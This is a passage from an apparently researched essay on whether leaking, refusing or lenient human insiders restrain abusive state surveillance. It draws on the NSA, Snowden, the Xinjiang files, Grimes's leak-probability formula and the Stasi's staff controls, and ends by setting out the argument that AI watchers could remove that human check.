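People far above Pyle had already objected to the Army's domestic spying, which is relevant because critics often ask why leakers did not complain to their superiors. Senior civilians in the Army later told Pyle in interviews that in spring 1969 they had asked the Justice Department to relieve the Army of the spying. The department's leaders decided that it should continue.

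In 2002, three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, and a congressional staff member, Diane Roark, complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. They said the NSA was wasting a fortune on a system called Trailblazer after rejecting a cheaper one that better protected Americans' privacy. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, helped the investigators. He had also told an NSA lawyer that he thought the agency's new warrantless surveillance was illegal, and the lawyer had assured him it was legal.

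The inspector general did investigate Trailblazer, and the NSA eventually abandoned it, but the surveillance continued. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five, looking for whoever had told The New York Times about the surveillance. By then Drake had given a Baltimore reporter information about waste at the agency, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. Their case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for misusing a computer, but he had lost his career and most of his savings.

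The official channel worked fairly well for a complaint about money but hardly at all for one about surveillance, perhaps because an inspector general can call a contract wasteful without challenging a programme the president has approved.

### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii, later said Drake's treatment was one reason he went to journalists. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 with a very large number of documents and met reporters there. On 5 June the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

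The leaked order was strong enough evidence for a court as well as a newspaper. That February the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to another NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their messages. Tatum had lost for much the same reason. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now cite the order and sue. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the mass collection of phone records. A month later Congress ended it and left the records with the phone companies, which had to search them when the NSA obtained a court order.

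An official oversight board had already reported in January 2014 that it could not find a single investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. As with the Army's files, the government could easily do without the part that ended.

Much else survived, including Upstream, the programme behind Klein's room. A year after the leak, Spiekermann (2014), in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, judged that American surveillance had not changed "in principle". German politicians and newspapers were furious, and an artist projected the words "United Stasi of America" onto the US embassy in Berlin. But most European governments had little wish to use what power they had to act on Snowden's documents, and they came to accept the surveillance because they thought they benefited from it.

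Spiekermann also thinks the comparison with the Stasi is historically inaccurate. Roland Jahn, who headed the Stasi files authority, said the Stasi existed to keep one party in power, whereas Western services at least claim to protect their citizens' freedom. Wolfgang Schmidt, a former Stasi lieutenant colonel, saw no such difference and said the NSA's powers would have been a dream come true for his old service.

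Snowden has lived in Russia since June 2013 and became a Russian citizen in 2022. American prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences under the Espionage Act. He says he did not choose Russia, since the United States cancelled his passport while he was travelling. His critics say he objected to surveillance but ended up under the protection of a state that practises it extensively.

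### Two sets of files from Xinjiang

In November 2019 *The New York Times* published material from 403 pages of internal Chinese documents about the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The newspaper described its source as a member of the Chinese political establishment who hoped the disclosure would stop party leaders, including Xi Jinping, from escaping blame. The documents included speeches by Xi and a script for officials to use with students who came home to find their parents gone.

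They also showed that Wang Yongzhi, the party leader in Yarkand county, had used his discretion. He built large detention centres as ordered, but then quietly released more than 7,000 people. The party removed and prosecuted him. Without the leak, outsiders might never have learned what he had done.

In May 2022 a group of news organisations published a second set, the Xinjiang Police Files, which they had received through the researcher Adrian Zenz. A hacker had taken the files from police computers in two counties. The files contained thousands of photographs of detainees, the youngest aged 15, and instructions for guards to shoot people who tried to escape.

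The police files were perhaps the more powerful evidence, because photographs of faces are harder to dismiss than speeches. But if the newspaper described its source correctly, only the 2019 papers came from an insider who turned against the system. As far as anyone knows, the hacker needed only a weakness in police computers, not an officer willing to turn against the system. Hackers could still steal files from a system that employed no human watchers.

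In both cases the people best able to act were the ones the documents implicated. China dismissed the reports as smears. In December 2019 its officials announced that everyone in the "training centres" had graduated, though researchers found that courts in Xinjiang had sent very large numbers of people to prison. It is hard to say how much the leak influenced the announcement, because satellite pictures and former detainees had already brought the camps to the world's attention.

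Foreign governments did act where they had power. In 2021 the United States banned most imports from Xinjiang unless the importer could show that they were made without forced labour. Several governments imposed sanctions on officials. These measures penalised the abuse but fell far short of freeing detainees. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on Xinjiang.

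Nobody outside knows what the source of the 2019 papers paid for the disclosure, or whether Chinese investigators ever found him or her.

### Disclosures in 2025

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli surveillance unit whose reservists had protested in 2014, was storing enormous numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Their sources included Microsoft documents, Microsoft employees and people in Israeli military intelligence. In September Microsoft said its own review had found evidence for parts of the report, and it cut off some of the services it provided to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

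This was quicker than anything that followed the 2014 letter, probably because Microsoft could act without asking the Israeli government. The company could refuse to store the calls, but it could not stop the unit from recording them. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere within days.

Charles Borges, chief data officer of the US Social Security Administration, made a formal complaint the same month about a database rather than a surveillance programme. He alleged that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group set up under President Trump, had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper security checks. He warned that someone might misuse or steal the records, but did not claim to know that anyone had. The Social Security Administration replied that the data were safe. Borges resigned a few days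 later, saying the agency had made it impossible for him to do his job.

### Who may decide to leak?

Pyle, Klein and Snowden, none of them elected, each decided on their own that the public should know something the government wanted to keep secret. Legal scholars and political theorists disagree about whether this should count for or against leaks as a check on surveillance.

Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, defends leaks in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014). He argues that all large organisations make mistakes, and that secret ones are especially bad at noticing them because the people who review a programme tend to share the assumptions of those who run it. In his view, an insider's conscience is useful because the organisation does not fully control it. He proposes a criminal-law defence for people who reasonably believe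 they are exposing serious wrongdoing or error, take care to limit the harm, and use a channel likely to inform the public.

The Army case fits his argument well. Ervin wrote that neither Congress nor the Pentagon's civilian leaders had a routine way to review the spying until former agents came forward.

American governments constantly condemn leaks but prosecute very few. *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), by David Pozen of Columbia Law School, argues that this suits senior officials, who pass secrets to reporters themselves when it helps them. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, reporters would know that any secret they still received had official approval, and they would trust it less. So the government tolerates some unauthorised leaks to keep its own believable. On this account, the public does gain some accountability, but mostly as a by-product, and officials can take much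 of it away when a leak hurts them enough, as they seem to have done by prosecuting Drake.

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, agrees with Benkler about much of the problem. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he argues that judges and legislators cannot oversee secret programmes properly because they depend on the executive for what they know. But he doubts that leakers are a good remedy. An official who sees only part of a programme may misjudge the whole, and may be settling a score. If he stays anonymous, nobody can examine his motives or hold him responsible for the damage. Sagar would excuse a leak only if the official has clear evidence of wrongdoing, discloses no more than necessary, avoids disproportionate harm to national security, and is willing to give his name.

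Pyle and Klein do well on this test, since both gave their names and disclosed fairly little beyond the programme they objected to. Snowden is harder to judge. He named himself, and a court agreed with him about the phone records, but a House committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents he took had nothing to do with individual privacy. He let journalists decide what to publish, who were no more accountable to voters than he was. The defector of January 1990 fails the test, even though he was right about Schnur.

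Sagar's objection is strongest where an elected government has approved a programme and a single employee overrules it. It is much weaker in Xinjiang, where voters never had a say and an official who gave his name would almost certainly have gone to prison. A leaker there can still do harm by misjudging what to release. The police files showed the faces of thousands of detainees, who had no chance to consent.

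## How the chance of a leak depends on the number of insiders

An insider here is anyone whose authorised access would let them expose a secret programme. Insiders rarely defect or blow the whistle, even in services that employ tens of thousands of people. But if each insider has a small chance of giving a secret away, a state that needs fewer of them should keep its secrets for longer.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) turned this idea into a formula. David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at Oxford, mainly wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. But he took one of his examples from the NSA, and his formula can apply to any secret that insiders might expose.

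### The formula

Let p be the chance that one insider exposes the secret in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that he keeps it is then 1 − p. As the philosopher Ryan Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, explains, two people both keep it with probability (1 − p)², three with probability (1 − p)³, and N people with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is therefore

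φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ (the Greek letter phi) as the yearly hazard, meaning the rate at which a secret that is still intact comes out. If N stays the same, the chance L that the secret has come out within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

where e is about 2.718 and e^(−φt) is the chance that the secret has survived. The hazard has no memory, so a secret that has lasted twenty years is exactly as likely to come out next year as one that began yesterday.

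When p is tiny and N is not enormous, φ is approximately Np. The risk of a leak then depends on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 300 people keeping a secret for sixty years run about the same risk as 3,000 people keeping one for six.

Grimes also tried to cover groups that shrink as members die or leave, and made a mistake. He took the number of people left in year t and calculated as if there had never been more. One of his curves started with 5,000 people and halved their number every ten years. The chance that their secret had come out rose to 12 per cent after 14 years and then fell, as though the public could forget it again. A reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced φt with the sum of the hazard over the whole period:

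L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(s)ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

With this calculation, the chance of a leak from the shrinking group never falls, and it levels off at about 30 per cent. The formula for a constant N was already correct.

The corrected version is the right one for a service that cuts its staff, but N should still count people who have left, because they keep what they know. Christopher Pyle and Mark Klein both went public only after leaving their jobs.

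### Three secrets that came out

Nobody can observe p directly, so Grimes worked backwards from three scandals. He assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to one half and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

For PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, Grimes used the agency's entire staff of 30,000 and a period of six years. This gives p = 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about a 1 in 250,000 chance per person per year.

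Grimes got almost the same rate, 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, from the Tuskegee study. From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, while hiding the diagnosis from them and giving them no effective treatment. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, made the study public in 1972. For the number of insiders, Grimes used 6,700, the number of officers in the service today. He counted 25 years of secrecy, starting in 1947, when penicillin was known to work but the men did not get it.

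The estimate of p is much higher for the FBI's forensic laboratory. Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing to his superiors about unsound tests before he exposed them in 1998. A later review found that at least 26 of 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony. Assuming 500 people and six years, p is 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 4,000, which is about sixty times the PRISM rate.

An organisation of 500 and one of 30,000 each kept their secret for six years, while one of 6,700 kept its secret for 25. These cases show no tendency for larger groups to be exposed sooner. Grimes's assumption that each extra insider adds to the risk is reasonable, but it does not come from his data.

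### Cutting the number of insiders

The table uses Grimes's formula and his estimates of p to show how the risk changes as the number of insiders falls. Grimes did not publish these figures.

| Insiders | Rate used for p | Chance of exposure within six years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | PRISM | 50% | 6 |
| 3,000 | PRISM | 7% | 57 |
| 300 | PRISM | 0.7% | 565 |
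| 300 | FBI | 35% | 10 |

Grimes chose p to produce the 50 per cent in the top row, so that figure is not a prediction. At the PRISM rate, a programme that cut its insiders by 99 per cent, to 300, would almost certainly stay secret for longer than the careers of everyone who ran it, but at the FBI rate those 300 people would have about a one in three chance of exposing it within six years. Because these estimates are so far apart, the formula is little use for predicting how long a small team would keep a secret.

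Leaks offer little protection against a small abuse. Over ten years, the chance that any of the six people in the Leipzig fitter's case exposes it is about 0.02 per cent at the PRISM rate and 1.5 per cent at the FBI rate. Ross similarly says that the argument from numbers cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

The formula also goes wrong for very large groups. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95 per cent, even if a whole country knows the secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead of years and found that with 886,640 drug company employees the chance would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks. The yearly version gives about three years for the same number of people, but the answer should not depend on the unit of time. Using N times p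 as the hazard avoids the problem and changes the NSA figure only from 50 to 52 per cent.

### Who knew?

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes counted everyone at the NSA, including janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people were involved in PRISM. Dentith (2019) makes a similar objection in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, arguing that some of those who collected and processed the data need not have known that the agency had obtained it illegally. Hagen (2022) quotes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the fullest critique of the model.

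Grimes knew that he was overcounting. A larger N gives a smaller p, which favours the conspirators, and he wanted to show that a hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA would still fail. This was sensible for his purpose, but it is misleading here. If only 300 people at the NSA really knew about PRISM, p was about 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, and 300 insiders had a 50 per cent chance of exposing it within six years, not the 0.7 per cent in the table. The lower figure comes from counting the whole staff when estimating p but only the real insiders when predicting the risk.

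In his 2021 paper, Grimes answers the objection that only a few members of a conspiracy might know what is going on. He says this cannot work in medicine because other scientists would check the results and find the fraud. That may be true of a fake vaccine trial, but outside researchers cannot check a secret store of intercepted phone calls. In 2016, Grimes had conceded that some political conspiracies might include people who did not know about the deception.

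Hagen also disputes the 25-year figure for Tuskegee. Doctors had deceived the men since 1932, so in his view the secret lasted 40 years. That lowers p to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, below the PRISM rate that Grimes treated as the best case for conspirators. But Tuskegee is an odd example of a secret, since the researchers published their findings in medical journals.

### Secrets that stayed secret, and leaks that failed

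Grimes could study his three cases only because all of them had been exposed. Suppose that a hundred agencies of the NSA's size each kept a similar secret and only one of the secrets leaked within six years. Someone who applied Grimes's method to that case alone would put the chance of exposure at 50 per cent, when it was really 1 per cent. Grimes accepted that his sample might make p too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Nobody can check this, because the number of secrets that governments still keep is unknown.

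He also assumed that any leak is enough to end a secret. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, Thomas Drake and William Binney had all disclosed something about NSA surveillance before Snowden did. At Tuskegee, Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded. A group of African-American professionals, including Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service, sent an editorial about the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, but nothing happened.

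So p combines the chance that an insider tries to expose the secret with the chance that the attempt works. Cutting staff reduces the number of people who might try, but it doesn't make the remaining people's evidence less convincing.

Insiders also differ in how much they can leak. Suppose 1,000 of an agency's 30,000 employees can see the whole programme and the rest know nothing useful. Dismissing 27,000 of the others would not change the risk of a leak, whereas removing the 1,000 would almost eliminate it. Grimes's formula doesn't account for this difference in access, which may be why the NSA planned to cut its system administrators after Snowden's leak, rather than simply its total staff.

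Insiders also influence one another, although Grimes treats their decisions as independent. Other former agents spoke out after Pyle did. Drake's prosecution probably deterred some leakers, but it also helped persuade Snowden to go to journalists. One leak can therefore make the next more or less likely, and it is hard to predict which.

### What one insider can take

A Stasi clerk could have walked out with at most a bagful of paper, and Werner Stiller needed microfilm to take more. An administrator with access to a whole database may be able to copy it in an afternoon.

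If the number of insiders falls to a tenth but each one's chance of exposing the programme rises tenfold, the overall chance of a leak stays about the same. It is hard to say whether each insider's chance would rise that much. Someone who can see the whole system is more likely to notice an abuse than a clerk who sees one index card, and can bring better proof of it. But such people are also well paid, carefully chosen and easier to watch because there are few of them.

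In *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015), Peter Swire argues that secrets that might once have lasted 25 or 50 years now tend to come out much sooner. Swire, a Georgia Tech professor, had served on the group that reviewed American surveillance for President Obama after Snowden's leak. His "half-life" corresponds roughly to the last column of the table, though he does not try to measure it.

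Most of his reasons have little to do with how much one person can copy. *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, his preview of the paper in Just Security, puts more weight on how easily leaks now spread. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, lawyers for *The New York Times* at first advised against publishing them. The newspaper later held its story on warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005. WikiLeaks showed that a leaker could put files online without a newspaper's help.

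Swire also thinks the people who now handle secrets are less inclined to keep them. Contractors move from job to job, and some have listed the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn. Nobody he spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would call him one. Although these are impressions from conversations, the gap is wide enough to suggest that attitudes differ.

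The businesses that carry people's messages have changed too. During the Cold War the NSA could rely on AT&T, which had long worked with the government. Instagram had 30 million users and only 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012. Grimes's formula would give such a small company a very low chance of a leak, but Swire expects companies like it to be less reliable because they have no record of keeping secrets.

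Swire makes a good case that p has risen in the United States, but not that it has risen enough to offset a large cut in N. His main example of the new danger is the 2015 theft of US government personnel records on 22 million people, but hackers carried out that theft, not insiders. His argument also applies poorly to a state that censors the internet and hires its engineers for their loyalty. A leaker there can still send files to a newspaper abroad, as the source of the Xinjiang papers did, but many of the people under surveillance may never read them.

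Swire advises officials to use "the front-page test" by asking how an operation would look if a newspaper revealed it. This may lead an official to drop an abusive programme before anyone has to leak it. Officials have much less reason to use the test if their government controls what newspapers print.

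## How states keep their watchers obedient

A service can lower the chance that an insider exposes a secret by hiring different people, paying them better or watching them more closely. The same measures may discourage officers from quietly sparing a suspect. This is the principal-agent problem again, with the ruler as the principal and the officer as the agent. The ruler wants the Leipzig fitter's remark on file. The officer may leave it out because he likes the fitter or wants to go home early, and his superiors see only the report he writes.

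The Stasi's personnel and disciplinary records show in unusual detail how it tried to keep its staff obedient. Jens Gieseke used these records for his study of the Stasi's full-time staff, a volume of the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*.

### Hiring people who had not applied

The Stasi chose its own recruits and normally turned volunteers away, because a volunteer might be working for a Western service. At least 1,409 people applied between 1968 and 1975, and the Stasi hired 21. From 1964 it rejected anyone in contact with relatives in the West. From 1969 it took nobody from outside the ruling party, the SED, except for jobs such as stoking boilers. Recruiters looked first at families who had brought up their children to support the state.

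This kind of selection mainly prevents infiltration and defection, but it can't detect how people change after they are hired. Werner Stiller reached West German intelligence through his girlfriend's brother in Bavaria, and no check on Stiller's own relatives would have found the brother. Selection also takes a lot of resources when a service applies it to everyone, as the Stasi did, from the kitchen staff to the minister. Gieseke counts the difficulty of finding suitable recruits among the signs of decay in the late 1980s.

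American agencies rely more on background checks, though Edward Snowden had a clearance and still leaked classified documents. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Protecting Against Leakers* (2013), put the cost of a top-secret clearance at about $4,000 per person. The process includes lie-detector tests, which he says do not work.

### Pay, flats and a savings bank

In 1989 a Stasi captain who ran informers and had at least ten years' service could earn up to 2,242.50 marks a month, while average earnings in state-owned industry were 1,172. Officers also had their own housing and their own shops, which apparently sold goods that the Stasi had confiscated from Western parcels. A special fund paid them a pension worth 75 per cent of their gross salary.

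Good pay makes an officer less likely to sell secrets and gives him more to lose if he is caught helping someone. The Stasi also used pay to monitor its officers. From 1974 they held their accounts at an in-house savings bank, where the service could inspect their finances. It treated a large overdraft as a weakness that a foreign service might exploit, and repeated overdrafts accounted for about a tenth of all punishments in 1989.

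Rewarding watchers with privileges is expensive, and it attracts people who want the privileges. Former officers told interviewers about colleagues who cared only about the money and would have done the same work for West German intelligence. Others abused their positions by having informers buy Western goods with operational funds, or by using subordinates as unpaid labour. Gieseke assumes that many such cases never came to light.

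### Two models of a self-serving service

Dragu and Przeworski (2018), in *Preventive Repression*, distinguish two temptations for security agents whose work the ruler cannot fully observe. In "politics", agents use their influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from power, as when a security chief demands a seat in the government. In "corruption", they enrich themselves without reducing the ruler's gains, perhaps by taking bribes from smugglers. Their *Appendix for “Preventive Repression”* models an agent who decides how much effort to divert from protecting the ruler and how to divide that effort between politics and corruption.

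In the model, a ruler is more likely to stay in power when politics is the agents' only temptation than when they can also engage in corruption, even though other people pay for the corruption. Both he and the agents are also better off without it, because opportunities for corruption distort the agents' incentives to prevent threats to him.

Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, use a simpler model to ask what a ruler gets for his money. He gives the service a budget B. The service spends S on security and keeps the rest, B − S. The regime survives with probability αS, where α (alpha) measures the service's competence. If the regime falls, the service loses a share γ (gamma) of what it kept. It therefore chooses S to maximise its expected gain:

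(B − S)(1 − γ + γαS)

The best choice is

S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or zero if that comes out negative.

With a budget of 0.6 and α = 1, a service that would lose everything if the regime fell (γ = 1) spends 0.3, half its budget, on security. It keeps the other half for itself, because it protects the regime only to protect that money. If it could still keep a fifth of the money after the regime fell (γ = 0.8), it would spend 0.175 on security. If it could keep half, it would spend nothing on security.

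In this model, the ruler spends more and gets less protection when corruption is worse. A large secret police force may therefore be weaker than it looks. Dragu and Gieczewski give the Stasi of the 1980s as an example.

The Stasi's privileges probably kept γ high, because a special pension and a service flat were worth little without the state that provided them. Good civilian jobs would have lowered γ. In 1986 the Stasi's head of personnel reported that 56 per cent of dismissals for "unsuitability" had begun with the officer asking to leave, citing better civilian prospects as one important reason.

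Neither temptation is a check on abuse. A service that pockets part of its budget has less to spend on pursuing both murderers and dissidents, so it becomes less effective against both. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model the service cares only about money, so the model doesn't cover an officer who leaves the fitter out of his report because he feels sorry for him.

### Teaching loyalty

States use indoctrination to influence the officer who could leave a remark out of his report without anyone finding out. If he believes the fitter who made the remark is an enemy, he will write it down anyway.

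The Stasi taught its staff a "socialist defence motive", which included hatred of the enemies of socialism. The old communists who ran the Stasi in the 1950s were probably the best teachers of this motive, and many of them had survived Nazi prisons and concentration camps. Rudi Mittig, later a deputy minister, recalled trusting his first superiors completely because they had proved themselves under fascism and he had not.

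A 1979 study at the Stasi's college found that fixed-term soldiers almost never signed up permanently out of political conviction alone. They also wanted secure careers, and some had found girlfriends in Berlin.

A service that relies on belief also needs its leaders to keep agreeing about what to believe. The Stasi had always held up the Soviet Union as its model, so Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms left its officers without one agreed line to follow. When East Germany banned the Soviet magazine *Sputnik*, a song group at the college mocked the ban, to loud applause. For a thesis finished in April 1989, a student there asked 62 officer cadets how the public saw their work. Forty-seven thought people would at least partly agree that it was "informing on one's own people". The cadets had good reason to give positive answers, so their private doubts may have been greater.

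### Compartments

Compartments limit each watcher to the information needed for their task. They make leaks smaller and keep people from seeing enough of a programme to object to it. Schneier thinks the NSA failed to limit Snowden's access in this way because, as a system administrator, he needed access to many computers and everything on them. The agency responded by requiring two people for administrative work on highly classified machines. Schneier warns that this can double staff costs, and that narrow access slows down an organisation whose needs keep changing.

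Compartments also depend on people not talking to one another. One reader of Schneier's essay, who said he had once held a high clearance, recalled that people with similar clearances discussed their work over beer.

Secrecy inside a service can also weaken the ruler's control. A department of the SED's Central Committee was supposed to supervise appointments at the Stasi, but its officials who handled Stasi matters were themselves Stasi officers on special assignment. In 1986 the number of senior posts the department oversaw fell from 94 to 37. Gieseke links its limited influence to the Stasi's growing secrecy.

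### Colleagues and logs

Several bodies within the Stasi watched its own staff. One department looked for spies in the ranks, another investigated crimes by officers, and the party ran its own disciplinary proceedings. In 1989 the personnel department's disciplinary branch had 50 posts for undercover officers, whom it could assign to watch their colleagues.

This makes it dangerous to confide in anyone. Forty-three veterans of Unit 8200 managed to agree on a letter of protest, and one man who lost his nerve simply didn't sign. Stasi officers planning such a letter would have had to assume that one of them was reporting the rest. An officer who left out a remark on his own had less to fear from informers, since he didn't need to tell anyone.

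Superiors can also threaten to release compromising material (*kompromat* in Russian) about a subordinate. Hubert and Little show in a formal model that such threats can make reports more honest and leave both sides better off. But the material may leak by accident, and the threat may silence a subordinate who would otherwise have told the truth, so a security service may learn less of what it most needs to know.

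Computers have made some of this supervision easier. An access log records who opened which file and when, and insider-threat software searches such records for unusual behaviour. An audit took only four days to catch the American serviceman who had looked up his former girlfriend. Schneier believes the NSA would have caught Snowden well before he flew to Hong Kong if his superior had received a notice each time he downloaded a file. The reader who recalled the talk over beer objected that an administrator with full access to a network may also have access to its logs.

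Logs are much more useful for detecting leaks than for detecting leniency. A leaker has to open or copy something, which the log records. But a listener who hears a joke about the president and types "nothing of interest" leaves the same log entry as a listener who heard nothing, so somebody has to listen to the call again to catch him.

### Punishment

The Stasi punished 18 per cent of its staff in 1957 and dismissed half of those it punished. By the late 1960s the share punished each year had settled at around 3 per cent, and by the end it was below 2 per cent. Gieseke thinks the service became more disciplined, but he warns that the figures also depended on how strict its leaders were at the time and that nobody knows how many offences went undetected.

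Most of the offences had little to do with politics. Alcohol played a part in about a quarter of the 1,301 punishments recorded in the first nine months of 1989, and careless talk accounted for 4.6 per cent. The Stasi's discipline protected its secrets and reputation but did very little for prisoners. The agency dismissed some officers for brutality in the 1950s, but it generally ignored the mistreatment of prisoners.

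The worst offence was going over to the enemy, which carried the death penalty until 1987. In seven known cases the Stasi abducted officers who had fled to the West, and East Germany executed them. In 1955 Ernst Wollweber, then head of the service, told his staff that every traitor would meet the same fate. The Stasi's own records give these numbers for people who fled:

| Period | Serving staff | Former staff |
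|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 92 | 308 |
| 1961–70 | 17 | 54 |
| 1971–80 | 2 | 5 |
| 1981–88 | 0 | 6 |

The desertion rate fell even more steeply than the number of desertions, because the staff was growing quickly. The Stasi had about 20,000 staff in 1962 and 91,000 in 1989, so two desertions in the 1970s amount to between one in 100,000 and one in 455,000 officers a year. The rate David Robert Grimes calculated for exposures of PRISM lies within that range.

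Punishment was not the only thing that kept officers from deserting. Until the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, an officer could reach the West by city train. The threat of punishment was also partly a bluff. Of the 484 people in the table, 120 came back, nearly all of them apparently by force, but the Stasi never caught most of the others. A list from 1988 shows that about a quarter of the registered deserters regularly visited East Germany, evidently without trouble.

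### Werner Teske

Captain Werner Teske worked in foreign intelligence, like Stiller. He had a doctorate in economics and had been a convinced communist when he joined, but by the mid-1970s he doubted the system and was planning to flee. He collected secret documents to offer the West Germans and put aside about 20,000 West German marks.

Teske never defected. In September 1980 he missed an appointment because he was drunk at home. The Stasi had tightened its internal security after Stiller's escape, and it now noticed irregularities in Teske's work. Officers found documents in his office safe. They later found more in his flat and discovered that he had embezzled operational money.

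A military court tried him in one day, on 11 June 1981. His lawyer argued that he had not defected and that no information had reached the West. The court sentenced him to death for espionage and desertion, and on 26 June an executioner shot him in the back of the head in Leipzig prison. His death certificate gave the cause as heart failure. Until after German reunification in 1990, his wife believed that he was still in custody somewhere.

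A court overturned Teske's death sentence in 1993. The sentence had been disproportionate even under East German law, because he had planned the crimes but had not carried them out. In 1998, a judge and a prosecutor from the trial each received four years in prison for perverting the course of justice.

Stiller later said that without his own escape two years earlier, Teske would probably have got a life sentence. If so, the court punished Teske partly to warn others, yet the state hid his death even from his widow. Erich Mielke, the minister, seems to have preferred a general threat. In February 1982 he told his senior officers that traitors should be executed, "if necessary even without a court judgment". Such severity also harms the service, because an officer who has hidden a few documents and then changes his mind cannot safely confess.

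Officers who simply wanted to resign were a more common problem for the Stasi. Superiors tried to keep them by offering a transfer, appealing to party discipline or threatening them. After they left, the Stasi used informers to watch them in their new jobs and tried to recruit them as informers too.

### Removing the people

A service can avoid much of this effort by employing fewer watchers. In August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency, which had about 1,000 system administrators, was working to cut that number by about 90 per cent. According to The Fiscal Times' *NSA Replaces IT Admins with New Computer Codes*, he said that people had been moving data and securing networks when machines could probably do it better, and that automation would also make the networks faster. The agency said that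 the effort had begun before Snowden's leaks and that the leaks had sped it up.

Alexander's speech shows that the NSA regarded its own trusted staff as a danger and automation as part of the answer. He was describing a plan, though, and the speech is not evidence that the agency ever completed it. Schneier agreed that needing fewer trusted people is the best defence, but he thought the NSA had adopted this approach too late.

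Dismissed administrators take their knowledge with them, and the former clearance holder who commented on Schneier's essay doubted it was wise to anger several hundred of them. The Stasi could use informers to watch its former staff, but the NSA has to rely mainly on secrecy agreements and the threat of prosecution.

The plan also addressed only leaking. Fewer administrators would mean fewer potential leakers, but an analyst could still misuse the system to look up a former girlfriend. Alexander told the same audience that "no one has willfully or knowingly disobeyed the law", but the following month the NSA's inspector general confirmed the 12 cases of deliberate misuse.

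### What heavy spending buys

The Stasi's experience suggests that a state willing to spend heavily can nearly eliminate defection, at least if it can also close its borders. No serving officer is known to have fled between 1981 and 1988. Preventing defection also prevents most public disclosure by insiders, since a Stasi officer who wanted to expose something could not publish it in East Germany.

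The same controls probably had much less effect on quiet leniency. The Stasi's list of offences for 1989 has no category for sparing a suspect. Some cases may be counted under its largest category, breaches of duties and orders, but the list covers only officers who were caught. Selection and indoctrination may have made lenient officers rarer, though nobody can say by how much. Such leniency also protected only one person at a time.

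Historians disagree about whether the Stasi's officers would have obeyed an order for mass arrests in 1989. Dragu and Gieczewski, relying on a book by the journalist John Koehler, write that Mielke gave such an order on 8 October and that local offices ignored it. That would be a far more important refusal than the individual ones described so far. Gieseke, who worked from the personnel files, finds that the chain of command held into the autumn. He thinks the officers would probably have overcome their scruples and used force if the party had ordered it, and that the demonstrators were safe mainly because the party's leaders hesitated to give the order.

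## The argument that AI watchers remove the check

The NSA wanted to replace most of its system administrators with software partly because any of them might leak. If AI can also do the work of listeners, analysts and clerks, a government could dispense with most of its other watchers too. Several writers fear that it would then be free of whatever restraint those people put on it. Their argument needs six premises, though few of them spell out all six:

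1. Abusive surveillance has needed a great many people.
2. Some of these people lie, leak or refuse.
3. Their lies, leaks and refusals have restrained abuse.
4. AI can do their work.
5. AI will not lie, leak or refuse.
6. The people still needed will be too few to matter.

If all six hold, a state that hands its surveillance to AI gets rid of a restraint on abuse.

Historians can test premises 1 to 3. They can be confident that abusive surveillance needed many people, because the Stasi had 91,000 staff and still left much of the post unread. They can also be confident that some watchers lied, leaked or refused, although most did what their superiors wanted. They can be much less confident that these acts restrained abuse. Christopher Pyle's article helped end the US Army's spying on civilians, but the interception that Mark Klein revealed continued, and phone warnings did not keep Alexander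 Podrabinek out of custody. An informer who invents a conversation restrains nobody and puts an innocent person at risk.

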